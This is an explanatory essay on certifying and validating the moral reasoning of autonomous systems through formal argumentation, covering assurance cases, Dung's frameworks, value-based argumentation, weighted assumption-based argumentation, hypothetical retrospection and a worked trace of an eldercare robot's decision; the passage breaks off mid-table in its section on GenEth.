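# Using argumentation to certify and validate the moral behaviour of autonomous systems

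## What is certified, and what counts as an argument

A value-driven system is a robot or program that chooses its actions by how far each promotes or harms stated values or duties. Researchers have built some so that every choice comes from explicit arguments for and against the options. This approach is appealing partly because the people who must approve such a system could then inspect its moral reasoning as well as its behaviour.

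*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that looks after an elderly patient. Her medication is due, the robot has reminded her, and she has refused. The robot could remind her again, try to engage her, charge its battery, go back to its waiting position, warn her that it will notify an overseer, or notify the overseer at once. The robot is a Value Driven Agent (VDA), a design that ranks actions with a principle that software extracted from ethicists' judgments, and in this situation it gives her the warning.

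A certifier, meaning whoever must decide whether care homes may use the robot, learns very little from the warning alone. The certifier also needs to know what information the robot had about the situation, which duties it weighed, who decided how those duties rank, and which objections it could consider. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two speeding cars. One breaks the limit because it has a wrong belief about the limit. The other has worked out that speeding briefly is the best way to avoid an accident. A speed camera would catch both, but they need different repairs, and the second may need none.

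### What a certificate covers

Certification is a decision by a responsible body, on evidence, that people may use a system in a stated context. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, defines it more narrowly as attestation by a third party, wording it takes from the standard ISO/IEC 17000. Attestation means issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. Gaia-X's *Attestation* repeats the standard's note that this assurance does not by itself give a legal guarantee. If the specified requirements omit something that matters to the patient, a properly issued certificate will not cover it either.

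The decision draws on both verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification is the right one for the purpose. NIST's *verification* and NIST's *validation*, from the glossary of the US standards institute, both include the ISO 9000 definitions, which differ by a phrase. Verification confirms with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements, and validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, from the systems engineers' reference work, has the blunter "The system was built right", and SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* has "The right system was built". NIST's *independent verification and validation* reverses the verbs, so that reviewers verify the requirements and validate the implementation. Readers of a safety document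 should therefore check which sense of "verified" the writer meant.

A certificate for the care robot might rest on any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the agent follows its stated principles. For the robot, this means that the rule ranking its duties did put warning first, given what the robot sensed, and that the robot will apply the rule the same way in other situations. This is a matter for verification, and calculation or proof can often settle it when the rule is precise.

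The claim that the principles suit this use is a separate one. A ranking of duties that works for mentally competent adults may be wrong for patients with dementia, or for a home where nobody answers notifications at night. Validation has to find such problems using evidence about patients and homes, because checking the robot's arithmetic would never reveal them.

Then there is the claim that the agent's actions are morally right: that warning this patient, on this evening, was the thing to do.

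One of these claims can be true when another is false. A robot can follow a bad rule exactly, or malfunction and do the right thing by luck. In the case of the speeding car, Fisher and colleagues add that German law, when they wrote, did not allow speeding even to save a life, on the ground that a driver should not endanger one person to rescue another. A car that sped to save its passenger would therefore have broken the law, whether or not speeding was morally right.

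The ISO wording does not forbid writing "acts rightly" into the requirements, which would make the moral claim part of validation. But the certifier would then need objective evidence that the system acts rightly, which was the original difficulty. Fisher and colleagues put the question of what makes a decision good outside their scope and observe that cultures differ over it. It seems fair for engineers to leave that question to others, but the omission creates a gap in the paper's definition of reliability. It defines a reliable system as one that consistently meets its requirements, "namely that it makes good decisions in all situations", without saying what a good decision is.

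### The agent's argument and the assurance argument

The word "argument" has two meanings in this field. An agent's argument is part of the system and supports or opposes an action. For example, the care robot should warn a patient because a warning would reduce her risk of harm. People make an assurance argument about the system, to show that its use is acceptable. For the care robot, they might argue that the designers looked for ways the robot could wrong a patient, dealt with each, and have evidence that the remedies work. An assurance case is an argument of this second kind that is written down and backed by evidence. Fisher and colleagues define it as showing that a system is acceptable for an intended use with respect to named concerns, such as safety or security.

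An agent's argument can serve as evidence in an assurance case, but it cannot replace the case. The robot's argument is about one patient on one evening, while the assurance argument covers every evening the robot might be in service and draws on test results and staffing plans that the robot does not have.

Engineers can write an assurance argument for a machine that has no arguments of its own to inspect, such as a cash machine. In *Arguments for Ethical Systems Design*, Verheij (2016) borrows the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and full ethical systems. Designers limit an implicit ethical system to the right kind of behaviour, as with a cash machine that pays out only to the person entitled to the money. A full ethical system contains an explicit ethical model and can justify its judgments when considerations conflict.

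Assurance arguments go back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people argue when they cannot prove a conclusion outright. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) argues that all the notations safety engineers use to draw their arguments are based on Toulmin's model, and describes its six elements. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented argument about the care robot.

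| Element | Role | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The robot deals acceptably with refused medication in homes with night staff |
| Data | Evidence for the claim | Reviewers objected to none of its choices in 200 supervised refusals |
| Warrant | The reason why the data bear on the claim | Refusals in ordinary homes resemble the supervised ones |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | A survey of refusals in twelve homes |
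| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim might fail | The patient refuses because the drug is making her ill |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | "Very probably" |

Hawkins also distinguishes two ways of challenging such an argument. A rebuttal gives a reason to deny the conclusion, for instance a report that the robot kept threatening a patient who had good grounds to refuse. An undercutting challenge attacks the link between the support and the conclusion. If it turned out that actors had played the patients in all 200 refusals, the robot might still behave acceptably, but the trials would no longer be evidence that it does.

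Assurance arguments also leave records, which are easily confused with records of the agent's own reasoning. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes a way to draft assurance arguments with generative AI and to store the history of each one: which evidence supports which claim, which version of the model drafted a passage, and which human reviewer approved it. An auditor can use this history to reconstruct how people and their tools came to approve the care robot, but would need a record of the robot's own reasoning to reconstruct how it came to warn the patient.

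### Logs, traces, explanations and justifications

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which collects design patterns for AI agents, gives code for a sample log entry that holds the time, the session, the name of the action and the phase, such as the moment before the action starts. The care robot's entry might read "20:02, session 14, warn, before". Under the same pattern, designers should also record why the agent decided to act, but the sample entry omits the reason. Fisher and colleagues describe another limit of logs. Engineers can extract a model of a system's behaviour from logs of real runs and check it against the rules, but the resulting certificate covers only the runs they observed.

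A trace records the steps from input to output. In the VDA, a decision tree uses perceptions (medication due, patient reminded, patient refused, battery full) to score every action on every duty, and the principle then sorts the actions. For autonomous agents generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to record how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

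An explanation answers somebody's question. If a nurse asks why the robot did not charge its battery, a useful answer gives only the relevant part of the trace, the comparison between charging and warning.

A justification gives reasons for thinking an action is acceptable by some standard. For example, "Protecting her from harm outweighed a small intrusion on her autonomy" is a justification, though not necessarily a good one. A visitor who had never seen the robot's code could give the same justification. A trace alone does not justify an action, because a robot that picked its actions at random would also have one.

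Writers do not always distinguish justification from explanation. Liao and colleagues list justification as a type of explanation, alongside trace and strategy. They cite a 1995 study of expert systems by Ye and Johnson, in which justification did the most to change users' attitudes towards the system. This is a slightly worrying reason to recommend justification, because a change of attitude shows that the reasons were persuasive, and persuasive reasons can be bad.

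An audit trail is a stored record of the inputs, arguments and priorities needed to reconstruct a decision later. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists what a reviewer should be able to learn from an after-the-fact audit: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, which component was responsible, and what protects the record against tampering. All five help establish whether the agent followed its policy. The policy is taken as given, so a verdict of "comply" doesn't show whether it suited the patient.

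### Which arguments survive

Toulmin's model shows how the parts of a single argument fit together. A value-driven system usually has several conflicting arguments and needs a rule for deciding which to accept. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, credits Toulmin with an excellent account of the structure of arguments and then gives a formal theory of their acceptability.

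Everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning that a new premise can make us withdraw a conclusion. In Verheij's example, a risk of collision ahead is a good reason to brake hard, until the driver notices someone close behind. Ordinary deductive logic does not help much with such arguments, because its conclusions still follow when premises are added.

Dung's basic object is the argumentation framework, a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* records which of them attacks which. The theory leaves out the arguments' subject matter and inner structure, so a framework can be drawn as a diagram with dots for arguments and arrows for attacks. Hawkins's rebuttals and undercutting challenges would both appear simply as arrows.

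A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *S* defends an argument *A* if, for every argument that attacks *A*, some member of *S* attacks that attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, which means someone could hold all its arguments together and answer every objection to them in the framework.

An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under a stated rule, and the rules differ in how bold they are:

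- The grounded extension is the cautious option. In a finite framework one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds whatever they defend, then whatever the enlarged set defends, and stops when nothing new comes in. Dung writes *F*(*S*) for the arguments that *S* defends; the grounded extension is the smallest set with *F*(*S*) = *S*. Each framework has exactly one, possibly empty.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Each framework has at least one.
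- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves nothing undecided. Some frameworks have none. Dung's example is a lone argument that attacks itself.

Every stable extension is also preferred. If no chain of attacks loops back on itself, all the rules give the same single extension, as in the case of the patient who refuses her medication.

The rules can give different results when there are loops. A standard example is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Liao and colleagues build four arguments from this. Two only state assumptions, roughly that Nixon is typical of Quakers in this respect and that he is typical of Republicans. The other two each draw a conclusion from one of those assumptions. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts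 an assumption the other relies on.

| Argument | Assumes that Nixon is | Concludes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | a typical Quaker | the assumption itself | nothing |
| Y2 | a typical Republican | the assumption itself | nothing |
| Y3 | a typical Quaker | Nixon is a pacifist | Y2 and Y4 |
| Y4 | a typical Republican | Nixon is not a pacifist | Y1 and Y3 |

The grounded extension is quick to find. It has to start from arguments that nothing attacks, and there are none, so it is empty.

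The preferred extensions are {Y1, Y3} and {Y2, Y4}. The set {Y1, Y2} is conflict-free, since neither argument attacks anything, but it is not admissible, because Y4 attacks Y1 and nothing in the set attacks Y4. The set {Y3} is admissible because Y3 attacks its only attacker, Y4. {Y3} is not preferred, however, because Y3 also defends Y1 against Y4, so the larger set {Y1, Y3} is admissible too. Nothing can be added to that set, because Y3 attacks both remaining arguments. The same reasoning shows that {Y2, Y4} is preferred. Both extensions are stable, because each attacks every argument outside it.

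A reasoner who follows the grounded rule therefore has no opinion on Nixon's pacifism. Under the preferred rule there are two complete points of view, and the framework provides no basis for choosing between them. If the two conclusions were instead "warn her" and "leave her alone", a reviewer would find that the robot could defend either choice but that its arguments didn't require either one.

An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension under the chosen rule, and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. (Liao and colleagues use "credulous" only for arguments in some extensions but not all, although their theorem matching the robot's choices to credulously justified actions seems to need the broader definition given here.) In the Nixon diamond, no argument is sceptically accepted under any of the three rules, while all four are credulously accepted under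 the preferred and stable rules. In this literature, an action is justified when the argument supporting it is accepted. An action justified in this technical sense need not be morally right, and a certifier who reads that an action was "justified" still has to ask which rule was used and whether the acceptance was sceptical or credulous.

Whether an argument is accepted also depends on which other arguments have been entered. Dung opens with two people whose countries are at war and who disagree about which side is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with one that does not recognise it. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. These arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and the exchange is a draw. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would excuse the failure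 to recognise it. This new argument attacks the reply and is not itself attacked, so the grounded extension now contains both of the first speaker's arguments. He wins because nobody has answered his accusation, whether or not it is true. A single counterargument to it would make the original exchange a draw again.

The care robot depends on its inputs in the same way. Liao and colleagues give it ten possible perceptions, including that medication is due, that the patient has refused it and that the battery is low. None of the ten records why she refused. If yesterday's tablet made her vomit, that is a serious argument against threatening to report her, but it attacks nothing in the framework because the robot has no input for it.

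## How values decide between conflicting arguments

An objection that never reaches the robot cannot change what it does, so designers and reviewers need a methodical way to find objections. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, developed one with colleagues. It starts from a standard form for arguments about what to do. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) describes this form: in circumstances R, doing A would bring about new circumstances S, which would achieve a goal G and promote a value V, so we should do A.

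A value in this sense is a social interest that someone wants to promote, such as liberty or safety, and it is more abstract than a goal. Getting a patient to take her tablet is a goal, while protecting her health is a value. The distinction helps explain disagreements in which nobody disputes the facts. A patient might agree that the tablet would do her good and still refuse it because she cares more about deciding for herself. A matching form of argument opposes an action because it would demote a value.

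### Questions that produce objections

Researchers call a stereotyped pattern like this an argumentation scheme. Its premises give a presumptive reason to accept the conclusion, and it comes with critical questions, which are standard ways to challenge any argument of that form. Atkinson and Wyner give two examples for this scheme: the circumstances may not be as stated, and the action may have unintended consequences. The table below extends the idea to each part of the scheme, using an invented argument for the care robot's warning. (The robot itself ranks duties and does not use this scheme.)

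| Part of the scheme | Invented argument | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Her medication is due and she has refused it | Did she refuse, or did she not hear? |
| Action | Warn her that the robot will notify an overseer | Can the robot do this? Would something gentler work? |
| New circumstances | She knows that someone will follow up | Would she understand the warning? What else would it cause? |
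| Goal | She takes the tablet | Would knowing this persuade her? |
| Value | Her health | Would the tablet help her? Does the warning harm another value, such as her autonomy? |

An unfavourable answer becomes a new argument that attacks the original one. For example, "She did not hear the reminder" contradicts a premise. Atkinson and Wyner call this kind of attack undermining, and it is in addition to the rebuttals and undercutting challenges already described.

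A reviewer can use the same questions as a checklist. For each argument in the audit trail, the reviewer asks whether the system could have raised each question, what information it would have used to answer it, and what it did with the answer. The question "Would the tablet help her?" covers yesterday's vomiting even though the robot has no input for it, but someone who knows about the vomiting still has to answer the question.

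Software can generate these arguments from a model of the situation. The designers list the possible states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and the values that each transition promotes or demotes. A transition yields an argument for the action if it promotes a value and an argument against it if it demotes one. Atkinson and Wyner note that in principle this produces all the arguments that fit the scheme in that model, and no others. This guarantee is useful to a verifier, but it covers only the states, actions and values included in the model.

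In *Rules are Made to be Broken*, Bench-Capon and Modgil give an example of the harm an incomplete model can cause. Bollards keep vehicles out of a park to protect its visitors. When a visitor has a heart attack, the ambulance cannot get in, so the rule against vehicles defeats its purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that agents should be able to reason from the values behind a rule and break the rule when those values require it. Such an agent needs a way to settle conflicts between values.

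### When an attack fails

In Dung's frameworks every attack succeeds, so there is no basis for choosing between two arguments that attack only each other, such as "warn her" and "leave her alone". Bench-Capon's *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) added values as a rational basis for that choice, and his *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) developed the idea.

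A value-based framework adds a value for each argument and a value order to the arguments and attacks of an ordinary framework. An attack by argument *A* on argument *B* fails if the order places *B*'s value above *A*'s. Otherwise it succeeds, even when both arguments promote the same value. One then looks for extensions in the usual way, using only the successful attacks. The holder of a value order is called an audience. Audiences can order values differently, so an attack can succeed for one and fail for another.

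Bench-Capon and Modgil report that if no loop of attacks stays within a single value, each audience gets exactly one set of accepted arguments, and that set is not empty. For an audience that ranks all the values strictly, this is because every loop involves at least two values and returns to its starting point, so somewhere in it an argument with a lower-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails and breaks the loop. With no loops left, all of Dung's rules accept the same set of arguments.

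Factual objections need separate treatment because a high regard for health should not entitle anyone to ignore an argument that the tablet in the dispenser is the wrong drug. Bench-Capon treats fact as if it were a value that every audience ranks highest, according to a reader's notes on his 2003 paper, *9.7-9.9, Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2007). On this view, people may choose how to rank life and property, but denying the facts is wishful thinking.

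The framework also restricts each argument to one value, but an argument can support several. For example, warning a patient might both protect her health and reassure her family. *Preference-based argumentation: Arguments supporting multiple values* generalises the theory to allow for this. Designers who use the original version must either split such an argument in two or decide which of its values matters.

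### One dilemma under two orders

Bench-Capon and Modgil use the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the grasshopper asks to be fed. In one of their variants, the ant owes the grasshopper payment for the singing, but the harvest has failed. The ant will starve if it pays, and the grasshopper will starve if the ant keeps the food.

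Two arguments are enough to represent the choice:

| Argument | Value promoted | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay: the ant owes the food, so it should hand it over | Justice | Keep |
| Keep: the ant would starve without the food, so it should keep it | The ant's life | Pay |

Suppose the ant ranks justice above its own life. Then Keep's attack on Pay fails, because Pay promotes the higher value. Pay's attack on Keep succeeds. Nothing now defeats Pay, so the only extension is {Pay}.

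Suppose instead that the ant ranks its life above justice. Pay's attack fails, Keep's succeeds, and the only extension is {Keep}.

Both derivations are correct. In each, the grounded, preferred and stable extensions coincide, so the winning argument is sceptically accepted, which is the strongest status these rules can give it. A reviewer who saw only one derivation would find a complete and valid justification, for paying in the first case and for keeping the food in the second. Bench-Capon and Modgil say that "either option can be justified" here and quote Thomas Aquinas in support of a starving person who takes another's property.

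A factual argument's attack succeeds regardless of how the ant orders its values. For example, suppose Store is the factual argument that the ant has a second store of food, so paying would not starve it. Store attacks and defeats Keep, which leaves no undefeated argument against Pay. The accepted set is therefore {Store, Pay} whichever value the ant prefers.

Pay, previously accepted under only some value orders, is therefore now accepted under all of them. Acceptance under some orders is usually called subjective, and acceptance under all orders objective, although an "objectively" accepted argument may still be a bad one. Bench-Capon points out elsewhere that people with different values can sometimes rationally agree in this way. Such agreement is useful to a certifier because disputes about how to rank the values cannot change the result. When an action is acceptable under only some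 orders, the certifier has to ask whose order the system uses and whether there is any good reason to adopt it.

Checking the order of the values is not enough, because somebody also had to decide which value each argument promotes. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe several ways of labelling the original fable, in which the ant has food to spare. Refusing to feed the grasshopper might promote the ant's pleasure, or it might promote justice, since the grasshopper knew that winter was coming. Giving it food might save its life or show compassion. If its singing deserves a reward, then giving promotes justice. An ant that always puts justice first would therefore refuse under one labelling and give under another. I expect these choices to get less scrutiny than the ranking, so an audit trail should include them.

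### From single actions to plans

A robot often needs several actions to reach a goal. In *Practical reasoning using values* (2019), Teze, Perelló-Moragues, Godo and Noriega present a formal framework for choosing a value-driven agent's actions and arranging them into plans.

The abstract suggests using argumentation either to build practical reasoning into value-driven systems or "for their design and certification processes". The paper develops only the first use. It contains definitions, proofs and a worked example about water policy, but no certification procedure, implementation or test. Because it only proposes how an agent might reason, a certifier could not cite it as evidence that the approach works in practice.

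An action in the framework has three parts: the values it promotes, its effects, and the preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it. The worked example has three actions that policy-makers might take to help farmers:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Values promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidise fertiliser | Low farm income, low salaries, high crop prices | High income, high salaries, poor water quality | Economic development, workers' well-being |
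| Control fertiliser use | Poor water quality, supervised application | Good water quality | Environmental protection |
| Modernise irrigation | Low farm income, dry zone, good water quality | High income | Economic development |

The agent uses arguments to decide whether a precondition holds, such as whether farmers apply fertiliser under supervision. Inspectors visit every month and the farms are in a low-rainfall zone, which suggests that they do, but the government has invested little in training the farmers, which suggests that they don't. The framework gives priority to the argument that uses more specific information, so the agent concludes that the farmers are supervised. It can therefore subsidise fertiliser and then control its use.

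Teze and colleagues use argumentation to settle conflicting information about the world. They use the value order later, to compare plans when more than one would reach the goal. In Bench-Capon's approach, by contrast, values decide whether attacks between arguments succeed.

Plans usually promote several values, so the agent must turn its ranking of single values into a ranking of sets of values. Teze and colleagues define several criteria for this. Under their criterion *s1*, a plan is better if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value of the rival plan. Under *s2*, a plan is better if, for each of the rival's values, it has one that ranks at least as high. Both criteria also include a condition that excludes ties. If all the values fall in a single order from lowest to highest, *s1* amounts to comparing the lowest-ranked value in each set and *s2* to comparing the highest.

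One abstract example from Teze and colleagues ranks values *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and so on, from most to least important. One plan promotes {*b*, *c*} and the other promotes {*a*, *b*, *d*}. The criterion *s1* favours the first plan because *c* ranks above *d*, while *s2* favours the second because *a* ranks above *b*. Two reviewers who agree on the value order could therefore still endorse opposite plans if they use different criteria. Teze and colleagues find *s2* more reasonable for an agent that wants to promote as many good values as possible, and consider a combination of the two criteria better still.

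The water example contains two slips by the paper's own definitions. First, it compares subsidising and then controlling fertiliser with modernising irrigation alone, but the agent cannot begin the irrigation plan because it needs good water at the outset and the starting state contains no information about water quality. Second, it states that the fertiliser plan wins under *s1*. The example ranks environmental protection above economic development and leaves workers' well-being incomparable with both, so *s1* fails and only *s2* gives the result. Neither slip affects the proofs, but a certifier would want a program to check such comparisons.

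A more serious difficulty is that this framework labels actions only with the values they promote. Subsidising fertiliser makes the water worse, but the comparison of plans does not count this as a loss to the environment. Controlling the fertiliser then restores the water, and the plan gets credit for environmental protection. An agent could therefore get moral credit for repairing damage it caused.

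The framework also lets an agent derive unstated preferences. The designers arrange values in a tree from general to specific, and the agent states preferences only between siblings (values with the same parent). To compare any other pair, it looks for ancestors that are siblings. In the example, economic development is a kind of social well-being, and the agent prefers environmental protection to social well-being, so it also prefers environmental protection to economic development. Teze and colleagues prove that these derived preferences never contradict the stated ones or form cycles. The proof does not cover whether economic development belongs under social well-being.

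### Putting weights on the facts

A value order alone does not distinguish a slight risk to health from a grave one. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) adds degrees by attaching numbers to facts. It builds on assumption-based argumentation, in which arguments attack one another's assumptions, as the arguments about Nixon did.

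Their main example is another care robot, whose patient refuses medication. The assumptions are two ethical principles, respecting autonomy and acting beneficently. Beneficence supports giving the medication if there is a health risk, while autonomy supports withholding it if the patient refuses. Giving it to a patient who refuses contradicts autonomy, and withholding it from a patient at risk contradicts beneficence. Without weights, the program produces two stable extensions, one for each principle, and no basis for choosing between them.

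Baldi and colleagues then give the risk a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. In their program, an attack has the same weight as the lowest-weighted fact it depends on. Both attacks depend on both facts, so both weigh 7. The user sets an inconsistency budget, which is the weight of the heaviest attack the program may ignore. With a budget of zero, the original two extensions remain. A budget of 7 lets the program ignore both attacks, which adds a third extension containing both principles.

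This third extension supports both giving and withholding the medication, but the robot cannot do both. Baldi and colleagues therefore compare the weights of the two actions. Withholding has a weight of 9, from the refusal, and giving has a weight of 7, from the risk, so the system slightly recommends withholding. A human operator can override it. They say they want the system to help people see an ethical conflict clearly, not to replace human judgment.

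The recommendation depends heavily on the risk estimate. The paper assumes that a separate risk-assessment system would output a risk of 7 out of 10 for a patient with 90% severity and 80% reduced mental capacity. Earlier in the paper, the same two readings produce a risk of 95%. Replacing 7 with 9.5 reverses the recommendation, because giving the medication then outweighs withholding it. A reviewer could follow every step of either calculation and still not know which estimate was sound.

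Baldi and colleagues deliberately put no weights on the principles, but this may not avoid ranking them. The refusal counts in favour of autonomy and the risk in favour of beneficence, so whoever scores reluctance and physical danger on the same ten-point scale decides how much of one offsets how much of the other. Baldi and colleagues leave to future work whether the program correctly implements the intended definitions and how much computation it needs.

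### Defending a choice after each outcome

Weights on facts are not enough for an agent to choose an action when it cannot predict the outcome. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed hypothetical retrospection for such cases. The decision-maker imagines looking back on the decision from each possible outcome and asks whether it would still be defensible, given what they knew at the time.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned this into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. Their example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still say that the chance was worth more than an apple, but someone who takes the apple has no comparable defence for passing up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends the coin toss.

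For each outcome of each action, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable, given that it led to this outcome with this probability. An argument for one action attacks an argument for another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did the other action's outcome violate a moral principle that this outcome did not?
- Was the other action more likely to violate that principle?

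Asking the latter question avoids faulting a sensible decision that happened to turn out badly. An action's acceptability is the total probability of the outcomes whose arguments nobody successfully attacks. The program looks for an action with an acceptability of 1 and, if there is none, takes the action with the highest acceptability.

The test case is an automated library. A student has an exam the next morning, and the system can tell from other students' borrowing records that one book is very useful. Recommending it would use those students' data without their permission, and there is a 0.05 chance that they would find out. If the system recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it, which raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.7. The student's overall chance of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 with a recommendation and 0.3 without.

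| What counts | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of staying silent | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | Stay silent |

The choice changes when discovery is more than 4.8 times as bad as passing is good, but the procedure provides no way to determine whether the right ratio is 4 or 5.

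In all three rows the program chooses the action with the higher expected value, as it always will when it uses a single numerical scale. The action with the highest expected value is safe from attack because the answer to the question about likelihood is always no. Any action with a lower expected value is attacked because at least one of its outcomes is worse than the best outcome of the leading action. For a system that uses one scale, hypothetical retrospection therefore provides a way to explain the choice but does not change it.

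Combining different moral theories can change the program's decision. Kolker and colleagues add a strict rule against misusing personal data to the version in which only passing counts. Every outcome of recommending breaks the rule, so recommending has an acceptability of 0. Staying silent is open to attack when the student fails, which happens with probability 0.7, so its acceptability is 0.3 and the program stays silent. If a record stated only that the program took "the most acceptable action", readers would not learn that the action's acceptability was only 0.3.

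The program can also place some benefits in a higher class, so that no quantity of lesser benefits outweighs them. This avoids having to set an exchange rate between the two, such as how many apples equal a holiday. Kolker and colleagues warn that a benefit in the higher class then takes priority however unlikely it is. They also assume that all the arguments share one set of facts and probabilities, which rules out the critical question of whether the circumstances are as stated. A reviewer has to check the facts and probabilities separately.

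In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) extend the method from single actions to plans. They test it on a dilemma from the legal and ethical literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die before the next delivery. He could take his neighbour Carla's insulin without her permission, but then she might die. One moral theory in the program considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. The designers can rank the theories or treat them as equals. The program picks the plan with the lowest non-acceptability, a measure of how open the plan is to later criticism.

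| Ranking of the theories | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Carla first | Wait at home | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a rule against stealing all equal | Take the insulin | 0.237 |

Taking the insulin gets a perfect score of 0 when Hal is ranked first, and leaving it alone gets the same score when Carla is ranked first. This is the ant's dilemma with probabilities added. A score of 0 means only that no objection succeeds under the chosen ranking, and a certifier who saw the score without the ranking might easily mistake it for moral approval.

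The paper describes the non-acceptability score as the probability of ending up with something to regret, but its formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on it, so splitting a rival plan's outcomes more finely could raise the score without any change in the situation. The paper also suggests that the 0.109 in the equal ranking probably comes from cases where Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway. Under its definitions, however, only the outcomes that are worse for Carla can count against the plan. The program chooses the same plan when Hal comes first, so no alternative offered him better prospects, and an attack on his behalf would fail the question about likelihood.

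The insulin problem has 286 combinations of state and time, and the program solved each version in under a tenth of a second on a laptop. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with problem size, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the current algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

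## A robot's decision traced step by step

The methods described so far take their rankings or weights from people who state them directly. The Value Driven Agent gets its ranking from a learning program, which searches for rules that reproduce ethicists' judgments of pairs of actions. Liao and colleagues print the learned rules and all the scores for one situation, so a reader can recompute the care robot's decision to warn the patient with simple subtraction.

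The robot's design comes from *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, who built it in simulation and as a physical machine. It could rank its actions but not explain the ranking, so Liao and colleagues added the arguments to explain it.

### From perceptions to scores

In each cycle, the robot reduces its sensor data and initial instructions to ten yes-or-no perceptions, scores each of its six actions on seven duties, sorts the actions, and carries out the one ranked first.

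On the evening in question, four of the perceptions are true: medication is due, the robot has reminded the patient, she has refused, and the battery is full. The other six are false. In particular, the robot has not yet warned her.

A decision tree turns these perceptions into scores through a series of questions. Each answer determines what comes next, and every path ends in a set of scores. A program derived the tree from example situations for which the project's ethicist had supplied the correct output. A score of 2 means the action satisfies the duty to a high degree, 1 means it satisfies the duty to some degree, 0 means it neither satisfies nor violates the duty, and a negative score means it violates the duty. "Wait" in the table means that the robot returns to its waiting position. The table omits two of the seven duties, interacting with the patient and preventing her from staying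 immobile, because all six actions score 0 on both.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Some entries are easy to follow. Notifying an overseer intrudes on the patient's autonomy more than warning her does, so it scores −2 rather than −1. Other entries are puzzling. Charging gets a point for readiness although the battery is already full, and no action gets a point for respecting her refusal. The table includes no reasons for its entries, and no later step in the process tests them.

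### Learning the clauses from cases

The rules that compare these scores come from a program called GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. The method suits ethics partly because it can work with few examples, and ethicists agree on few cases.

Each example, or case, consists of two actions and a verdict on which is better. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's to get a positive case, and reverses the subtraction to get a negative case.

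GenEth outputs a list of clauses, which Anderson and Anderson call a principle. Each clause sets a lower bound, for every duty, on the difference between two actions. One action ranks above another if their differences meet every bound in at least one clause. GenEth searches for a principle that covers all the positive cases and none of the negative ones.

GenEth begins with one clause whose bounds are as low as the scales allow, so the clause covers every case. It then raises the bounds until the clause no longer covers any negative cases. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth starts another clause for that case at the lowest bounds and repeats the process.

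Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. Two of their cases show the procedure. The differences below are, in order, for preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

| Situation | Better action | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|---|
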